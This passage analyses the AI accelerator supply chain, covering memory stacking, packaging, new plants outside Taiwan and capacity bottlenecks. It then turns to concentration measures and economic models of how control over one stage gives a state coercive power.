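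SK hynix melts the solder for the whole stack of memory chips at once and then fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron have mostly put a film between the layers and pressed each chip down with heat. With either method, small failure rates compound. If each of twelve bonds succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of the stacks are good, but if each succeeds 95% of the time, only 54% are.

Each Rubin accelerator has eight stacks of memory totaling 288 gigabytes, so one rack needs 576 stacks. Silicon Wire's *Chips & Architecture*, an industry newsletter, estimates that SK hynix has about 70% of Nvidia's orders for this generation of memory, HBM4. Samsung is the other main supplier. Micron, the American company that is third in the market, has struggled to join them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says Nvidia asked for speeds well above the industry standard and considers Micron effectively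 out of contention to supply Rubin. Silicon Wire, however, still counts Micron as a contender and reports that it is building up to 15,000 wafers a month.

SemiAnalysis also expected the first Rubin accelerators to move about 20 terabytes of data a second, short of Nvidia's target of 22, because memory makers had trouble reaching the required speed. A company with a working HBM factory may therefore still be unable to supply Nvidia in an emergency. If South Korea withheld its memory, Micron could replace only a small part of it. The United States would also have no direct control over Micron's HBM factories, which are in Taiwan and Japan.

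### Packaging and testing

The chips are tested while they are still part of the wafer, because one bad chip in a package can waste the good ones. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer apart and places the processor chips and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. In the version of CoWoS that Nvidia uses, small silicon bridges inside this layer carry the densest connections. The plant mounts the assembly on a substrate, which spreads the connections far enough apart to solder them to a server's board.

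Taiwan's packaging plants depend on Japan most for the substrate. Its insulating layers are made of a film called ABF, and Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all of it. Nittobo, also Japanese, dominates the supply of the special glass cloth that keeps the substrate stiff. Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron and Kinsus in Taiwan turn these materials into substrates. Japan would lose little revenue by withholding the film, although doing so would also hurt its own substrate makers.

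Large packages are hard to make because silicon, resin and substrate expand by different amounts when they heat up, which bends the package and can break connections. 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, that TSMC now mass-produces packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once. Wei believes no other company can do this. But packaging problems led Nvidia to drop a version of Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, with four processor chips in one package, according to Schilling in *Probleme beim Packaging*.

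Finished packages go through further tests at high temperature and full power. Taiwan is strong at this stage as well. Nvidia lists the testing company KYEC and the packaging company SPIL among its partners there.

### New plants outside Taiwan

TSMC's first Arizona factory makes large numbers of processors for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, but none of them becomes a finished accelerator in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reports that TSMC sends every chip it makes in America about 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging. When the factory produced its first processors for the GB300, a later Blackwell product, in July 2026, they were also flown to Taiwan, as Saleem (2026) notes in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*.

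The table shows when plants elsewhere expect to take on the main stages.

| Plant | Work | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first factory | 4-nanometre processors | Already in production |
| TSMC Arizona, second factory | 3-nanometre processors | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, second factory | 3-nanometre processors | 2028 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging and testing | Early 2028 |
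| SK hynix, Indiana | HBM stacking and packaging | Second half of 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, packaging plant | CoWoS and related methods | Before 2029 |

TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto makes image sensors and other chips that do not need the latest processes, so Japan cannot yet replace any of Taiwan's work on accelerators. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with heavy state funding, hopes to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027, but it has never made chips in volume.

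TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona. It will start moving machines into its third factory there in September 2027 and is preparing the site of a fourth (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). To close the packaging gap, it signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to buy packaging services from Amkor, an American company (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*). Intel already packages its own advanced chips in New Mexico, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million Google accelerators in 2028.

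Tom's Hardware expects the first accelerators with American-made processors, American packaging and American-packaged memory around 2028 or 2029, but they would still depend on Asia. SK hynix's Indiana plant will stack and package memory, but the DRAM chips will presumably come from its factories in South Korea. The substrates would come mostly from Japan and Taiwan. South Korea and Japan could therefore still block production by withholding their parts, while Taiwan would have less power over American supply than it does now.

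TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad. It plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants on the island over the next several years and five or six overseas (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

### Building the server

A server maker solders the packaged accelerators to boards and slides the boards into trays. Each of the 18 computing trays in a Vera Rubin rack holds four accelerators and two Vera processors. Separate switch trays connect all 72 accelerators so closely that software can treat them almost as one. Liquid pumped through cold plates on the chips carries the heat away. The server maker runs the whole rack under load before delivery to find leaks and weak parts.

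The best-known server makers are Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese. Nvidia says that more than a million rack components come together from 25 factory sites in Taiwan. Foxconn also has a large server operation in Guadalajara, and several of its competitors build servers in northern Mexico, close to American customers. In South-East Asia, Quanta and Inventec have plants in Thailand, and Wiwynn, a Wistron affiliate, has one in Malaysia. Foxconn and Wistron are adding plants in Houston and Fort Worth.

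Racks also need a network to join them into a larger cluster. Nvidia's newest switches put optical components in the same package as the switch chip, so that data leaves the package as light, which takes less power. TSMC makes the optical engines, so networking depends on it too. The switches also need lasers, whose supply an analyst on TSMC's October call described as tight. Coherent, an American company, is expanding a laser factory in Texas.

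Server assembly is much easier to redirect than chipmaking. *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* (Lee, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwan's server makers relied on older Nvidia systems, custom servers for Google and Amazon, and ordinary servers while they waited for Vera Rubin volumes to grow. Neither Mexico nor Malaysia has a strong veto at this stage. A ban by either would delay deliveries, but companies could shift much of the work to other countries within months.

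Assembling AI servers in the United States can make the supply chain look more domestic than it is. Nvidia plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure there over four years, but that figure is the value of complete systems, including accelerators imported from Taiwan. Asian suppliers account for about 90% of Nvidia's production costs, up from about 65% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's exposure to Asian supply chains for components hits 90%*. Higher memory prices probably explain part of that rise, because factories do not move that quickly.

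### Why one factory cannot take over from another

Chip factories are poor substitutes for one another. Plants for analog chips, power chips and older processors often make a mixture of products, but the OECD found the greatest specialisation in the chips that matter most for AI servers, advanced processors and standard memory, where a small number of plants dominate. A DRAM factory, for example, is full of equipment for making capacitors, which hold each bit as a tiny charge, and it lacks the tools and recipes for an advanced processor's transistors and wiring.

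Even two factories that make the same kind of chip may be unable to take over each other's work, because each has tuned its machines to its own recipe. A customer also has to test chips from a new plant before using them in products. Packaging has similar barriers, because a method that works for a small package can fail on a larger one.

TSMC has some room to adjust within its own network. It is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre lines in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, and it can shift some production among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, which are neighbouring generations run by one company. Moving production to a new site is slow even within the same company. TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020 and made its first Blackwell wafer there in October 2025. Much of that time went into constructing the building and training staff, so a move to a ready factory could be faster,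 but no company keeps an advanced factory empty as a backup.

### What limits output in late 2026

Advanced packaging in Taiwan is probably the stage with the tightest supply in late 2026, with 3-nanometre wafers close behind. In January, TSMC's managers described their own wafer supply as the main bottleneck for AI, ahead of electricity, according to Statementdog's Chinese transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He also welcomed Intel's competing packaging method, EMIB-T, because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which makes sense only if packaging runs out before wafers do.

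Customers are also competing for the same packaging lines. Silicon Wire reports that Google cut its 2026 production target for its own accelerators from 4 million to 3 million after Nvidia secured more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. Wafers are scarce too. According to 郑, Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that customers kept raising their orders. The shortage may be smaller than those orders suggest, since customers who fear missing out have a reason to order more than they need.

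There is a good case that memory is the real limit. AsiaAI.FYI's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin* (2026), which draws on Korean reporting, argues that Nvidia's growth depends on HBM suppliers. Memory makers also earn gross margins of up to 86%, compared with about 66% at TSMC, which suggests that buyers are bidding harder for memory. But Wei says TSMC avoids sudden large price rises, so its lower margin does not prove that its capacity is easier to get.

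The clearest signs that memory may limit output concern 2027. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia is testing versions of Rubin Ultra with much less memory because the HBM shortage is worsening. Nvidia has also reduced the Vera processor's separate low-power memory because suppliers' plans for 2027 allot the company too little, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia adjusts Vera CPU design to address memory supply shortfalls*. Memory may well overtake packaging as the tightest stage in 2027.

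A state that wants to apply pressure without a complete ban has the most leverage at the stage with the least spare capacity. If Taiwan cut exports of packaged accelerators by a tenth, deliveries would fall almost at once, because no plant elsewhere has spare capacity. A similar cut in server assembly might have little effect. A complete ban on any essential input, however, would stop production once stocks ran out, even if that input had been plentiful.

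Nvidia is paying to relieve several of these shortages. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. The extra capacity should arrive from 2027 through 2028, about when the American packaging plants are due to open.

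## What market shares and trade data show about concentration

A 60% share of a market means one thing if a single rival has the rest and another if thirty small suppliers do. Economists therefore combine all the shares in a market into one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Hirschman published an early version in his 1945 book, to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. Competition authorities now use the index to judge mergers. The formula is:

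HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one supplier's share, written as a fraction. Squaring the shares gives large suppliers more weight. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. American authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

HBM had three suppliers in 2025. The largest had about 57% of the market, and the published Herfindahl-Hirschman index implies that the other two had about 22% and 21%. The index is the sum of the squared percentage shares, which here is 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by that number gives 2.4, so the market is about as concentrated as one with 2.4 suppliers of equal size.

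### From AI models back to gallium

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the whole AI industry on this scale, from the models people use to the metals in the hardware.

| Stage | HHI | Largest share | What it counts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | About 1,150 | 19% | Companies | One service's traffic, July 2026 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 63% for the top three | Companies | Revenue estimates |
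| EDA software | 2,030 | 74% for the top three | Companies | Market-research estimates |
| HBM | 4,174 | 57% (SK hynix) | Companies | Market-research estimates |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 90% (TSMC) | Companies | Market-research estimates |
| Gallium | 9,804 | 99% (China) | Countries | Official US estimates |
| EUV lithography | About 10,000 | 100% (ASML) | Companies | ASML is the only maker |

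The figures for EUV and gallium are the most reliable. Those for memory, packaging and design software depend on market-research firms' unaudited estimates, which can change from quarter to quarter. The cloud figure uses revenue as a stand-in for computing power. The model figure is the weakest because it comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. It excludes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so the real market is probably more concentrated. Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu leaves out their squared market shares, so each index is a minimum.

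Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises from finished AI services back towards raw materials, while regulators pay most attention to the models. The stages in the table broadly fit that pattern, except for copper mining, at 1,206. The ranking also measures concentration among companies at some stages and among countries at others. China has several gallium producers, so gallium's index would be lower if it were calculated by company.

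For a veto, concentration by country usually matters more than concentration by company, because a government can give the same order to every company under its authority. Design software has an index of 2,030 by company, only slightly above the American threshold for high concentration. But if American companies have 96% of the market, as Lin's older data suggest, the index by country is at least 9,200. South Korea's two HBM makers together have almost four-fifths of the HBM market, so grouping companies by country raises the index from 4,174 to about 6,600. Akimitsu finds a similar gap for AI models. The index is around 500 when based on the number of leading models each developer releases, but more than 5,000 when developers are grouped by country, with nearly all of that due to the United States and China.

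### Why a cheap input can still be dangerous

A supplier with a very high share can raise its price or stop selling. Akimitsu argues that for most materials in AI hardware only the second matters, and starts from the input's share of the product's cost:

θ = p × x / C

Here p is the input's price, x is the amount used in one unit of the product, and C is the cost of making that unit. A small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage.

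If a gas makes up 0.1% of the cost of an accelerator and its price rises tenfold, the accelerator costs 0.9% more when the factory uses the same amount, which buyers would hardly notice. But if the factory cannot get the gas, it cannot make any accelerators. Chips are likewise a small but essential input to weapons. Hillrichs and Wölfl (2025), in *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, calculate that the chip industry contributed about $6 billion to American national defence in 2022, roughly 1% of total defence demand, although modern weapons and communications would not work without it.

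Chipmakers also have some protection when a material is a small share of their costs, which Akimitsu's argument leaves out. A company that sells accelerators for tens of thousands of dollars can outbid almost anyone for a few grams of material. If China halved its gallium exports, makers of cheap lights would probably stop buying first, and makers of AI hardware would pay whatever the remaining metal cost. To keep gallium from them, a ban would have to cover nearly all the supply, including resale through other countries. HBM is different because it is expensive enough to affect the accelerator's price.

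### Concentration in the ground and at the refinery

If one country has all the refineries, others can build their own, but if it has all the ore, they can only stockpile the metal or find a substitute. Akimitsu separates these cases by calculating the index by country at successive steps. Reserves here are the part of a deposit that companies can extract profitably at current prices with current technology.

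| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | No figure |

Concentration increases at every step of the supply chain for which there are figures. China processes 93% of the world's graphite with 32% of the reserves, and refines 79% of the cobalt with barely 1% of the reserves. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either.

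Copper, graphite and cobalt matter to AI mainly for power supply and batteries. Rare earths and tungsten are more directly involved in chipmaking, and China holds a larger share of their reserves, just over half of each. Both are also hard to replace. Magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong as neodymium magnets, and substitutes for tungsten only reduce the amount needed.

Gallium has no reserve figure because it occurs in traces wherever there is bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product between bauxite and aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium. They could do so by adding recovery equipment to existing plants, without opening a mine. Gallium is therefore one of the easier minerals for other countries to produce, even though it has the highest index.

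### What trade data add

Unlike market shares, customs records show who sells to whom. Hillrichs and Wölfl used them to follow 72 categories of goods: 16 materials, 29 kinds of equipment, and 27 kinds of finished chips and related parts. Trade in these categories came to $1.2 trillion in 2022. The figure of 75 chip types in EconPol's summary of the study is a separate count, roughly the number an industry survey distinguishes.

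South Korea, Taiwan and China account for about half of all exports of finished chips. South Korea leads in memory, and China and Taiwan are the two largest exporters of every other type of integrated circuit. The United States, Germany and Japan compete with them in power chips, optical chips and sensors. These six, along with the Netherlands, Singapore and Malaysia, are the nine economies that regularly rank among the top three exporters of chips, materials or equipment.

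Hillrichs and Wölfl measured trade dependence between each pair of countries by dividing exports minus imports by their total trade. The result is 1 if a country only sells to the other and −1 if it only buys. South Korea, Taiwan and China all have deficits with the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, which sell them machines and materials. The Netherlands has a deficit with Germany, which fits ASML's reliance on German optics. China is the second-largest exporter of logic chips, the kind that process data, with 14% of the world total, but it buys about 40% of all imports. The OECD's 2025 mapping of the industry reports that these trade dependencies are growing.

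The trade data are good evidence that each side depends on the other, but they don't show that the dependence is equal. A deficit in dollars is little evidence of which side could go longer without the other's goods. Large buyers also have some power over sellers, and the two biggest importers of a typical product in the study account for 37% of world trade in it.

Customs records also miss some of the most important links. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC as files, which customs officers don't record. The records leave out domestic sales too, such as when a Chinese factory sells chips to a Chinese phone maker.

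### Suppliers of suppliers

A country can depend on Taiwan without buying anything from it. An American carmaker might buy a control unit from Germany that contains a Taiwanese chip. Input-output tables can trace such links, because they record how much each industry buys from every other industry, at home and abroad. If A is the table of inputs needed per dollar of output, and y is what final customers buy, then total output x is:

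x = y + Ay + A²y + A³y + …

The term Ay covers the direct inputs, A²y the inputs to those inputs, and so on back along the chain.

For the OECD paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* (2023), Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues built tables that separate chips from other electronics. They found that five economies produced about three-quarters of the chip industry's value added in 2018, and that chips were further from the final customer than almost any other product. Chips made up around 8% of the value of finished electronics, compared with 2% for coal, oil and gas. A stoppage in one Asian economy could therefore spread to many industries that do not buy from it directly.

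National accounts treat a factory's machines as investment rather than as inputs, so the method leaves out ASML, a serious gap for AI chips. The tables also don't account for inventories or substitutes. Only five economies publish sufficiently detailed tables, and China isn't one of them, so Haramboure and colleagues filled in its figures using those of an economy with a similar chip industry.

The results also seem to undercount American design. In the tables, the United States and Japan together account for about 20% of value added, but design creates about half of the industry's value, and American companies do about half of the design. Statisticians may be classifying some companies without factories under trade or services.

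### Headquarters or factory

Most market shares assign a company's sales to one country, but the rule for choosing that country varies. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* uses the headquarters of the ultimate parent company. By that rule, California's Mattson would count as Chinese and Britain's Arm presumably as Japanese. Some companies are hard to place by any rule. OECD's *The chip landscape* gives the example of STMicroelectronics, a chipmaker incorporated in the Netherlands with its legal headquarters in Switzerland and factories in Singapore, France and Italy.

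The OECD instead counts chip factories by location. This choice matters less for the five largest producing economies, where domestic companies own most of the capacity, than for Singapore, Malaysia, Ireland and Austria, where foreign companies built most of the factories. The governments of those four countries have little control over the designs and manufacturing recipes that the factories use.

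Market shares also depend on what is measured. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026) puts China first in foundry capacity, with more than 26% of the world total, but gives it only about 6% of chip revenue. Tung's figure of more than 78% for Taiwan is presumably based on sales. These figures can all be right, since a wafer of advanced processors sells for many times the price of a wafer of simple chips. Capacity figures are also rough. The OECD relies on commercial databases that contain many estimates and probably miss some Chinese factories.

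### Where the market begins and ends

Any concentration index depends on which products count as one market, and the categories in trade data are too broad to show the strongest chokepoints. The most concentrated product in the data is photographic plates, with an index equivalent to 4,000. EUV machines would score 10,000 on their own, but customs officers record them under the same code as other chipmaking machines. AI accelerators are likewise grouped with processors of every kind.

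Taiwan's share of advanced processors also depends on the definition. The OECD counts every process below 20 nanometres as advanced. Factories in Taiwan can start the equivalent of 1.55 million 8-inch wafers a month on such processes, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China, so Taiwan has at most 56% of world capacity. The older figure of 92% covers only processes below 10 nanometres, and Taiwan's share for Rubin alone is 100%.

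A market can also be defined too narrowly. Akimitsu argues that narrow markets are justified because each covers a step that buyers cannot work around. This is reasonable for EUV machines at the most advanced processes, but less so for packaging. The 90% figure for packaging is TSMC's share of CoWoS, its own method, and excludes Intel's competing method, which Google has reportedly booked for millions of accelerators. The packaging index of 8,100 is therefore probably too high for a buyer with time to redesign.

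### No measure of replacement time

Gallium and EUV machines have almost the same concentration index. Other countries could start recovering gallium within a few years using a method they already know, but a second maker of EUV machines would probably take much longer to emerge. Market shares, trade balances and input-output tables do not reflect this difference.

*Mapping of the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, by the Austrian research institute WIFO, places more than 20,000 companies along the chain and finds that the United States and China occupy almost complementary parts of it. Such a map can identify companies that might replace a lost supplier, but it does not show how soon they could do so. That depends on spare capacity, stocks and approval times, which companies rarely publish. The OECD's agreements with its data providers also prevent it from releasing details about individual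 firms.

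## Economic models of when control of one stage gives a state power

Market share measures power only under an assumption about how buyers respond when supply stops. In the simplest model, buyers can do nothing, because every stage is required and none can replace another.

### When every stage is required

Let P, M and K be the number of accelerators for which there are enough processors, memory and packaging. Output Q is then the smallest of the three:

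Q = min(P, M, K)

Suppose that a month's processors and packaging are enough for 100 accelerators, but the memory is enough for only 40. Output is 40, and parts for another 60 pile up in warehouses. The country that makes the processors could cut its exports by more than half without affecting output. If the country that makes the memory cuts its exports by a tenth, output falls at once to 36. If memory makers then expand until they can supply 120 accelerators, processors and packaging limit output to 100, and the memory country could withhold a sixth of its production without reducing output.

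These differences disappear under a complete ban, because output is zero whenever any input is zero. Each of the three countries can stop all output, so their power can't sensibly be divided into shares that add up to 100%. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign-policy website, similarly describes TSMC, ASML and the suppliers of design software, optics and chemicals in the real chip industry as each necessary but not sufficient.

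The model is too strict in assuming that every accelerator needs the same fixed amount of each input. Nvidia is already testing accelerators with less memory. If designers could halve the memory in each one, the supply that limits production to 40 accelerators in the example would be enough for 80, though each would be slower.

### When a target gives in

States often threaten to withhold an input in order to get something else. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, model a powerful state that makes demands of foreign companies and governments. It has no legal authority over them, so they obey only if obeying leaves them better off:

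cost of obeying ≤ loss from the threatened refusal

A target will accept a state's demand only if complying would hurt it no more than the threatened loss. Economists call this a participation constraint. The state's power over the target is the burden of the heaviest demand the target would still accept, which equals the threatened loss.

Maggiori's lecture slides, *Geoeconomics* (2026), apply the condition to ASML. Washington demands that the company stop selling to Chinese customers such as SMIC, China's largest foundry, and threatens otherwise to impose the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's accounts give a rough idea of what it could lose either way. By obeying in full, it would have lost the profit on about €9.5 billion of Chinese sales in 2025, or less if other customers took some of the machines.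 By defying the rule, it could have lost its American suppliers. Without the light sources from San Diego it could build no EUV machines, which would have put much of its other €23 billion of sales at risk. On these figures ASML should obey, but if China had bought four-fifths of its machines, the company might have tried to redesign them without American parts instead.

Washington could also press the Dutch government, which can order ASML to stop. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares threatening a country's industries directly with threatening its government. In the paper's model, a small country has one industry that cannot produce without the powerful state's input and a second that can also use a rival's technology. The powerful state wants the second industry to stop using the rival's technology, but most of its power is over the first.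 If it threatens the government instead, it can use the first industry's dependence to change what the second one does.

Threatening companies has a different advantage. Each small company that drops the rival's technology makes it less useful to the others, but considers only its own losses when it gives in. A government would consider the combined damage and resist more. This advantage hardly applies to ASML, a single large company with no Dutch competitors. The United States has a stronger case for pressuring the Dutch government, because that government also cares about trade, defence and other matters in which it depends on the United States.

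The threatened loss can come from outside the chip industry. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* attributes much of a powerful state's strength to joint threats, in which the state punishes defiance in one area with penalties in several. The United States could, for example, combine a ban on chip technology with exclusion from the dollar-based financial system. A country with one strong chokepoint and little else, such as the Netherlands, has fewer threats to combine.

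A threat also has to be believable. Carrying it out costs the state sales, so a target may expect the state to back down. Clayton and colleagues argue that a state dealing with many targets over many years may accept a loss now so that others believe its later threats. That argument fits the United States better than a state that might use its chokepoint only once.

### Measuring the threatened loss

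In most industries buyers can replace a lost input in part, at a higher cost. Maggiori gives a simplified measure of what the target country loses:

Loss ∝ −Ω × ln(1 − ω) / (σ − 1)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and ln is the natural logarithm. The other symbols are:

- Ω, the spending share: how much of the target's total spending goes on this kind of input.
- ω, the controlled share: how much of that spending goes to suppliers that the threatening state controls.
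- σ, the elasticity of substitution: how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If σ is 6, a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price reduces purchases from it by about 6% relative to the others.

The formula is derived from the rise in buyers' costs when the state withholds its share. Buyers are left with the remaining 1 − ω of the market, so the cost of getting the same use out of the input rises by a factor of (1/(1 − ω)) to the power 1/(σ − 1). The logarithm of this factor is −ln(1 − ω)/(σ − 1), and multiplying it by Ω scales the effect to the input's importance in the economy.

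*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) sets σ at 6 for goods and most services and at 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace. The table shows the resulting multipliers on Ω.

| Controlled share | Multiplier if σ = 6 | Multiplier if σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 85% | 0.38 | 2.43 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 2.95 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 3.84 |
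| 99% | 0.92 | 5.90 |

If a country spends 2% of its budget on an input with σ = 6, a state that controls 90% of the supply scores 0.9% and a state that controls 99% scores 1.8%. These scores are useful for ranking threats. The full version multiplies them by four to convert them into lost profits, and that factor depends on an assumption about returns to scale.

The full version also accounts for the target's domestic production, which can matter more than anything in the table. If a state controls 99% of the foreign supply but the target makes 80% of what it uses, the multiplier falls from 0.92 to about 0.09 under the economists' settings for goods. Even an imperfect domestic industry therefore protects a country well, provided it can expand.

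Using trade data for 2019, Clayton and colleagues find that Chinese power comes almost entirely from goods, while finance is a major source of American power, especially when allies join in. The allies they assume include the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Britain, which together hold nearly all the chip stages outside the United States and China. But the results are of little use for understanding chips, because the calculation puts all goods and non-financial services in one category, with the same σ for EUV machines as for furniture.

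### Why a small rival matters

When a state's controlled share falls from 99% to 90%, its multiplier drops by half, although it has lost less than a tenth of its market. The multiplier depends on how much supply the target can still get elsewhere, which rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%. A further fall to 80% reduces the state's remaining power by only about 30%.

The rival gains very little of what the first state loses. With 10% of the market and σ = 6, its own multiplier is just 0.02, so a buyer can escape most of one state's pressure without becoming dependent on another. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, use this result to warn American officials against taking comfort in China's small share of global finance. They argue that most of the damage to American power would come as China's share rose from 1% to 10%.

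The warning needs two qualifications for AI chips. First, the calculation assumes the target can buy as much as it likes from the rival at an unchanged price. That is reasonable for a small country, as the economists say, but not for a buyer as large as China. A rival with a tenth of the market would need years of construction before it could supply China. Second, the rival has to be willing to sell.

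### Where the formula breaks down

A country that loses an input with no substitute loses at most everything it would have earned by using it. That loss is large but finite, so the model in which every stage is required applies here. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, an industry that relies wholly on one input would give up at most its entire profit to keep it. The formula, taken literally, would give the states behind ASML's monopoly of EUV machines infinite power, because its logarithm grows without limit as ω approaches 100% and its denominator approaches zero as σ approaches 1.

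The formula can also understate an input's importance. A cheap chemical has a tiny Ω, so it gets almost no weight even if a factory cannot run without it. The formula works well for inputs that buyers can replace by paying more, but poorly for the few they cannot replace.

Whether an input has a substitute depends partly on what the buyer wants. DUV machines, for example, can replace EUV machines only if the buyer accepts more expensive processors. Withholding EUV machines could therefore almost completely block a company trying to compete with TSMC on cost, but only raise the price of chips for a state buying them for its army.

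### How soon a refusal bites and how long it lasts

Clayton and colleagues intend their measure for the medium run, when buyers have had time to switch among existing suppliers but not to build new industries. They leave "time to build" to later research, so the measure does not apply to the first weeks of a refusal to supply or to its tenth year.

For materials that a factory uses up, subtraction gives a rough estimate of when a refusal to supply them will stop production, and for how long. If the stock lasts S months and a replacement takes R months to arrive, production stops after S months and stays stopped for R − S. With four months' stock and a ten-month wait, production continues for four months and then stops for six. Doubling the stock cuts the stoppage to two months. If the refusing state needs a result within four months, perhaps because troops are already moving, the refusal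 may cause alarm but will not reduce output in time.

Durable goods behave differently because those already installed keep working. If a country owns 100,000 accelerators and normally adds 50,000 a year, then a year into a complete ban it still has 100,000, two-thirds of what it would have had. After three years it has 40% of what it would have had, even if none has failed, and the missing chips would have been newer and faster. The ban makes the country fall steadily behind without switching off any AI system.

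A ban on chipmaking machines acts one stage earlier in the supply chain. Existing factories keep producing, and output is lost only when a planned factory fails to open. If suppliers also stop servicing installed machines, output from existing factories falls too. If a tenth of the remaining machines failed each year, 73% would be left after three years.

The refusals that do harm soonest are therefore often not the ones that last longest. Withholding photoresist would soon stop a factory, but rival chemical companies would have a strong reason to develop a replacement. Withholding EUV machines does harm slowly, but a copy might take more than a decade. A second article in War on the Rocks compares American restrictions on chips with Chinese restrictions on rare earths on five criteria, including durability, and concludes that the American ones do more damage and would last longer. That is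 plausible for a long contest, but in a short one China might do more harm, since a toolmaker without magnets cannot finish its machines, while a Chinese data centre without new accelerators can keep using its old ones.

### When several states hold a veto

A chain of required suppliers is less reliable than any one of them. Suppose that six are in six different countries and each country has a 5% chance of refusing in a given year. If the decisions are independent, the chance that none refuses is:

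0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

Supply therefore has about a one-in-four chance of failing within the year, although each supplier is 95% reliable. If refusals are also independent from year to year, the chance of five years without one is about 21%.

Real refusals are not independent. A powerful state presses others to join in. The United States typically gets SWIFT to take part in its financial sanctions, and Clayton and colleagues point out that a further threat often lies behind such cooperation. Retaliation also links decisions. In the 2025 confrontation over export controls, Beijing responded to an American move ten days later with new licensing rules for rare earths. A war over Taiwan would change every government's calculation on the same day. But a government that expects retaliation may decide not to refuse at all.

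Linked decisions can make supply more secure when every state's part is needed, but they make it less secure when suppliers can replace each other. If all six states always acted together, with the same 5% chance of refusing in a given year, supply would survive 95% of the time instead of 74%, because their refusals would fall in the same years. Two independent alternative suppliers, each with a 5% chance of refusing, would both refuse only once in 400 years on average. If they always acted together, both would refuse once in 20 years, as often as a single supplier. The Dutch and Japanese makers of DUV machines are alternatives of this kind, so an agreement between their governments gives each of them power that neither has alone.

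### Insurance and fragmentation

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* models how targets prepare for threats from a powerful state. Governments first decide how much to support domestic alternatives. The powerful state then makes its demands, and production follows. Because the powerful state demands as much as each target will accept, the target ends up no better off than if it had refused. The target can therefore best protect itself by making refusal less harmful.

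Suppose a country earns 100 with the foreign input but, because it has neglected its own industry, would earn only 40 without it. The powerful state can then demand up to 60, leaving the country with 40. If the country instead gives up the input in advance and builds an alternative, it earns 60. It therefore builds the alternative, but total earnings fall by 40 and the powerful state collects nothing. If the powerful state binds itself never to demand more than 20, the country continues to use the input and keeps at least 80, so both are better off.

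One country's exit can also push others out. Where an input gets cheaper or more useful as more people use it, each departure makes staying less attractive. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop", in which each government protects itself and ignores the harm to the others. They interpret institutions such as the World Trade Organization partly as promises by strong states to limit their demands. They cite Russia as a country that prepared successfully for sanctions. After the 2014 sanctions, it developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which helps explain why the 2022 sanctions had a somewhat muted effect.

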